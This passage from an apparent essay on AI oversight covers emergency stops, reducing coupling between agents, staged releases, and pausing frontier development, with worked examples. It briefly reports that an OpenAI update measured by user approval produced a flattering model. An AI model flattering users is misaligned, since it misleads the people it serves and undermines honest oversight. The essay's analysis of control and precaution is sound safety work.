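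Aircraft carriers offer a way to ease Perrow's dilemma. Even the most junior sailor can abort a landing, but Dulac and colleagues note that this authority does not extend to approving one. A company could let any engineer stop an AI agent but allow only a central team to restart it. Local staff could then act immediately on what they alone can see, and their mistakes would usually cause delays rather than new faults.

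Aborting a landing on an aircraft carrier works because the pilot can usually go round and try again. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel still produced heat and needed cooling. Stopping one part of a tightly coupled system can also harm the others, as when a payment service halts and thousands of orders pile up behind it. Engineers therefore have to design a safe stopped state and rehearse reaching it. They should also make sure an emergency stop saves a record of what the system was doing, because otherwise they will have little evidence for diagnosing the problem later.

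### Loosen the coupling

Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, proposed dividing complex, tightly coupled systems into units joined by monitored links, even though this makes the systems less efficient. Air traffic control works this way. Dulac and colleagues describe how controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the handovers between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous.

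Even a partial separation can help a great deal. Suppose each failure in a large group of AI agents causes R further failures on average. If R is below 1, the expected total from one initial failure is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each agent failure causes R further failures on average, one initial failure leads to a total of 10 when R is 0.9 and 2.5 when R is 0.6. Cutting R by a third therefore prevents three quarters of the failures. If R is 1 or more, the total has no limit and a failure can spread through the whole group. An overseer can lower R by giving agents separate copies of files, or by delaying messages between them, without first learning why the agents fail.

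Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen for cases such as a car that a language model helps to control. A person would confirm an operation before the car carried it out, and so could catch an error. The screen suits rare actions that can wait, but it would be useless when a driver has half a second to brake. Frequent screens would probably cause approval fatigue.

Separation also fails if the units share a hidden weakness. Dulac and colleagues mention an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off each one. Fifty agents on fifty separate computers may likewise fail together if they are copies of one model with the same flaw. Cutting some links would also defeat the system's purpose. For example, agents that can't see one another's edits can't easily build software together.

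### Release in stages

A staged release exposes a few users to a new version before everyone gets it. Suppose a fault affects 1 million conversations a day at full release, developers need to see 10,000 affected conversations to detect it, and withdrawing the version takes another day. With a full release, the fault affects 1.01 million conversations. If only 1 per cent of users have the new version, detection takes a day instead of about 14 minutes, but the fault affects only 20,000 conversations. The number affected before detection is the same in both cases, so the benefit comes from limiting the harm while the developer withdraws the version.

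Testing an update on a small number of users first works only if the developer measures the right thing. OpenAI tested its update this way, but it measured whether users liked the model, and a flattering model can score well on that. OpenAI now plans an optional "alpha" stage for some updates, in which volunteers give direct feedback before release. Their feedback may catch problems that this measure misses, although volunteers may differ from other users, and people who enjoy flattery may not report it.

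Knight also installed its code in stages, starting on July 27. But the new trading programme did not begin until August 1, so those stages could not show how the servers would handle its orders. Installing in stages also let different servers run different versions, which added complexity. In a useful first stage, Knight would have sent a few real orders to every server and checked the output.

A staged release can miss harms that appear only at full scale. If 1 per cent of traders try a new agent, the trial can't show what happens when most of the market sells at the same signal. It can also miss slow harms, since a two-week stage reveals little about loneliness after a year. Releasing changes one at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a fault. But if six changes each need a two-week stage, the release takes 12 weeks, and the outside world may have changed by then.

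### Slow the change itself

The other strategies limit the damage from a change, while deliberately slowing AI development gives overseers more time before the next one. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. It said that companies were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on reducing the risks could keep up.

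In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei proposed that AI companies in general wait 60 to 90 days.

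One company's delay probably has little effect on the overall pace of AI, because other companies can keep training. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If there were six more generations, as Häggström (2026) supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, more than twice the modelled delay of 37 days.

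A delay can help oversight even if it hardly changes the date of superintelligence. If auditors need three weeks to establish a finding about a new model, a 14-day delay ends before they finish, while a 60-day delay leaves them more than five weeks to act on the finding. But delays improve general accuracy only modestly. If a developer that releases a model every 26 weeks adds six weeks to every cycle, and each release changes as much as before, the rate of drift falls by 19 per cent. In the observation-window model with random steps, this reduces the overseer's smallest error by only about 10 per cent. A single six-week delay would do less, unless the developer used the time to fix a specific weakness.

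People disagree about how much slowing is enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years. He thinks this probably requires an international agreement, since the US is not that far ahead of China, and he favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because it would postpone AI's benefits and authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited alone for a year would probably lose its lead and most of its influence over how others build AI.

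### When the evidence is incomplete

A pause often has to begin before anyone knows whether it is necessary. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators of complex systems should sometimes act on partial information, because it may be too late to intervene effectively once the evidence is complete. Border closures, for example, do most to contain a pandemic before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Similarly, an AI regulator might tighten safety standards when interim tests suggest a dangerous capability, without waiting for final results.

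Their argument depends on how the costs grow. Harm that spreads through connected systems can multiply with each day of delay, while the cost of a precaution usually just adds up. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an AI tool has a serious fault. If there is a fault, it has done £1,000 of harm so far, and that total will double every day. Pausing the tool costs £500 a day, and finding out whether the fault is real takes a week.

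| How the harm grows | Expected extra harm from waiting a week | Cost of pausing for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every day | 5% of £127,000 = £6,350 | £3,500 |
| Rises by £1,000 a day | 5% of £7,000 = £350 | £3,500 |

Pausing is cheaper in the first case, even though 19 out of 20 pauses would be unnecessary. In the second, it costs ten times as much as it is expected to save. The length of the investigation also matters. If it took only three days, the expected extra harm from doubling would be just £350, compared with £1,500 for the pause. Overseers therefore need to know how fast a harm could spread, which depends largely on coupling. Kolt and colleagues likewise treat the degree of interconnection as central to deciding when precaution is justified.

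Kolt and colleagues also want regulation to adapt as new information arrives, but adaptation has limits when change is fast. Alvin Toffler argued in *Future Shock* (1970) that people and institutions can become overwhelmed if change outpaces their ability to adjust. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel argued for letting people experiment freely within rules they understand and can expect to last. Such rules take time to develop, and rapid change can make them obsolete before people have learned to rely on them.

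Volatility is harder to manage when an agreement depends on many conditions. If an agreement works only while five conditions hold, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of changing in a year, the agreement has a 59 per cent chance of lasting the year. With thirty such conditions, the chance is 4 per cent. A regulator who revises the agreement after every change may never have a stable version to learn from. This is a reason to slow the few technologies that could change many conditions at once, rather than innovation in general. The effects of faster house-building, for instance, are much easier to foresee.

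Acting too soon can cause harms that the table leaves out. Patients may wait longer for a treatment that AI would have helped to discover. After repeated false alarms, people may start to ignore warnings. A rule based on an early misunderstanding may stay in force long after the evidence has changed. Some responses also require more knowledge than others. Partial evidence would have justified disconnecting Knight's router, but it was a poor basis for removing code from seven working servers.

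A regulator could reduce these drawbacks by giving each early measure an end date and stating what evidence would extend it. If a 30-day pause ends automatically unless tests confirm the danger, a false alarm causes a delay of at most 30 days. But the tests must produce a result in that time. For a slow harm such as growing loneliness they usually can't, and the pause would then end whether or not the danger was real.
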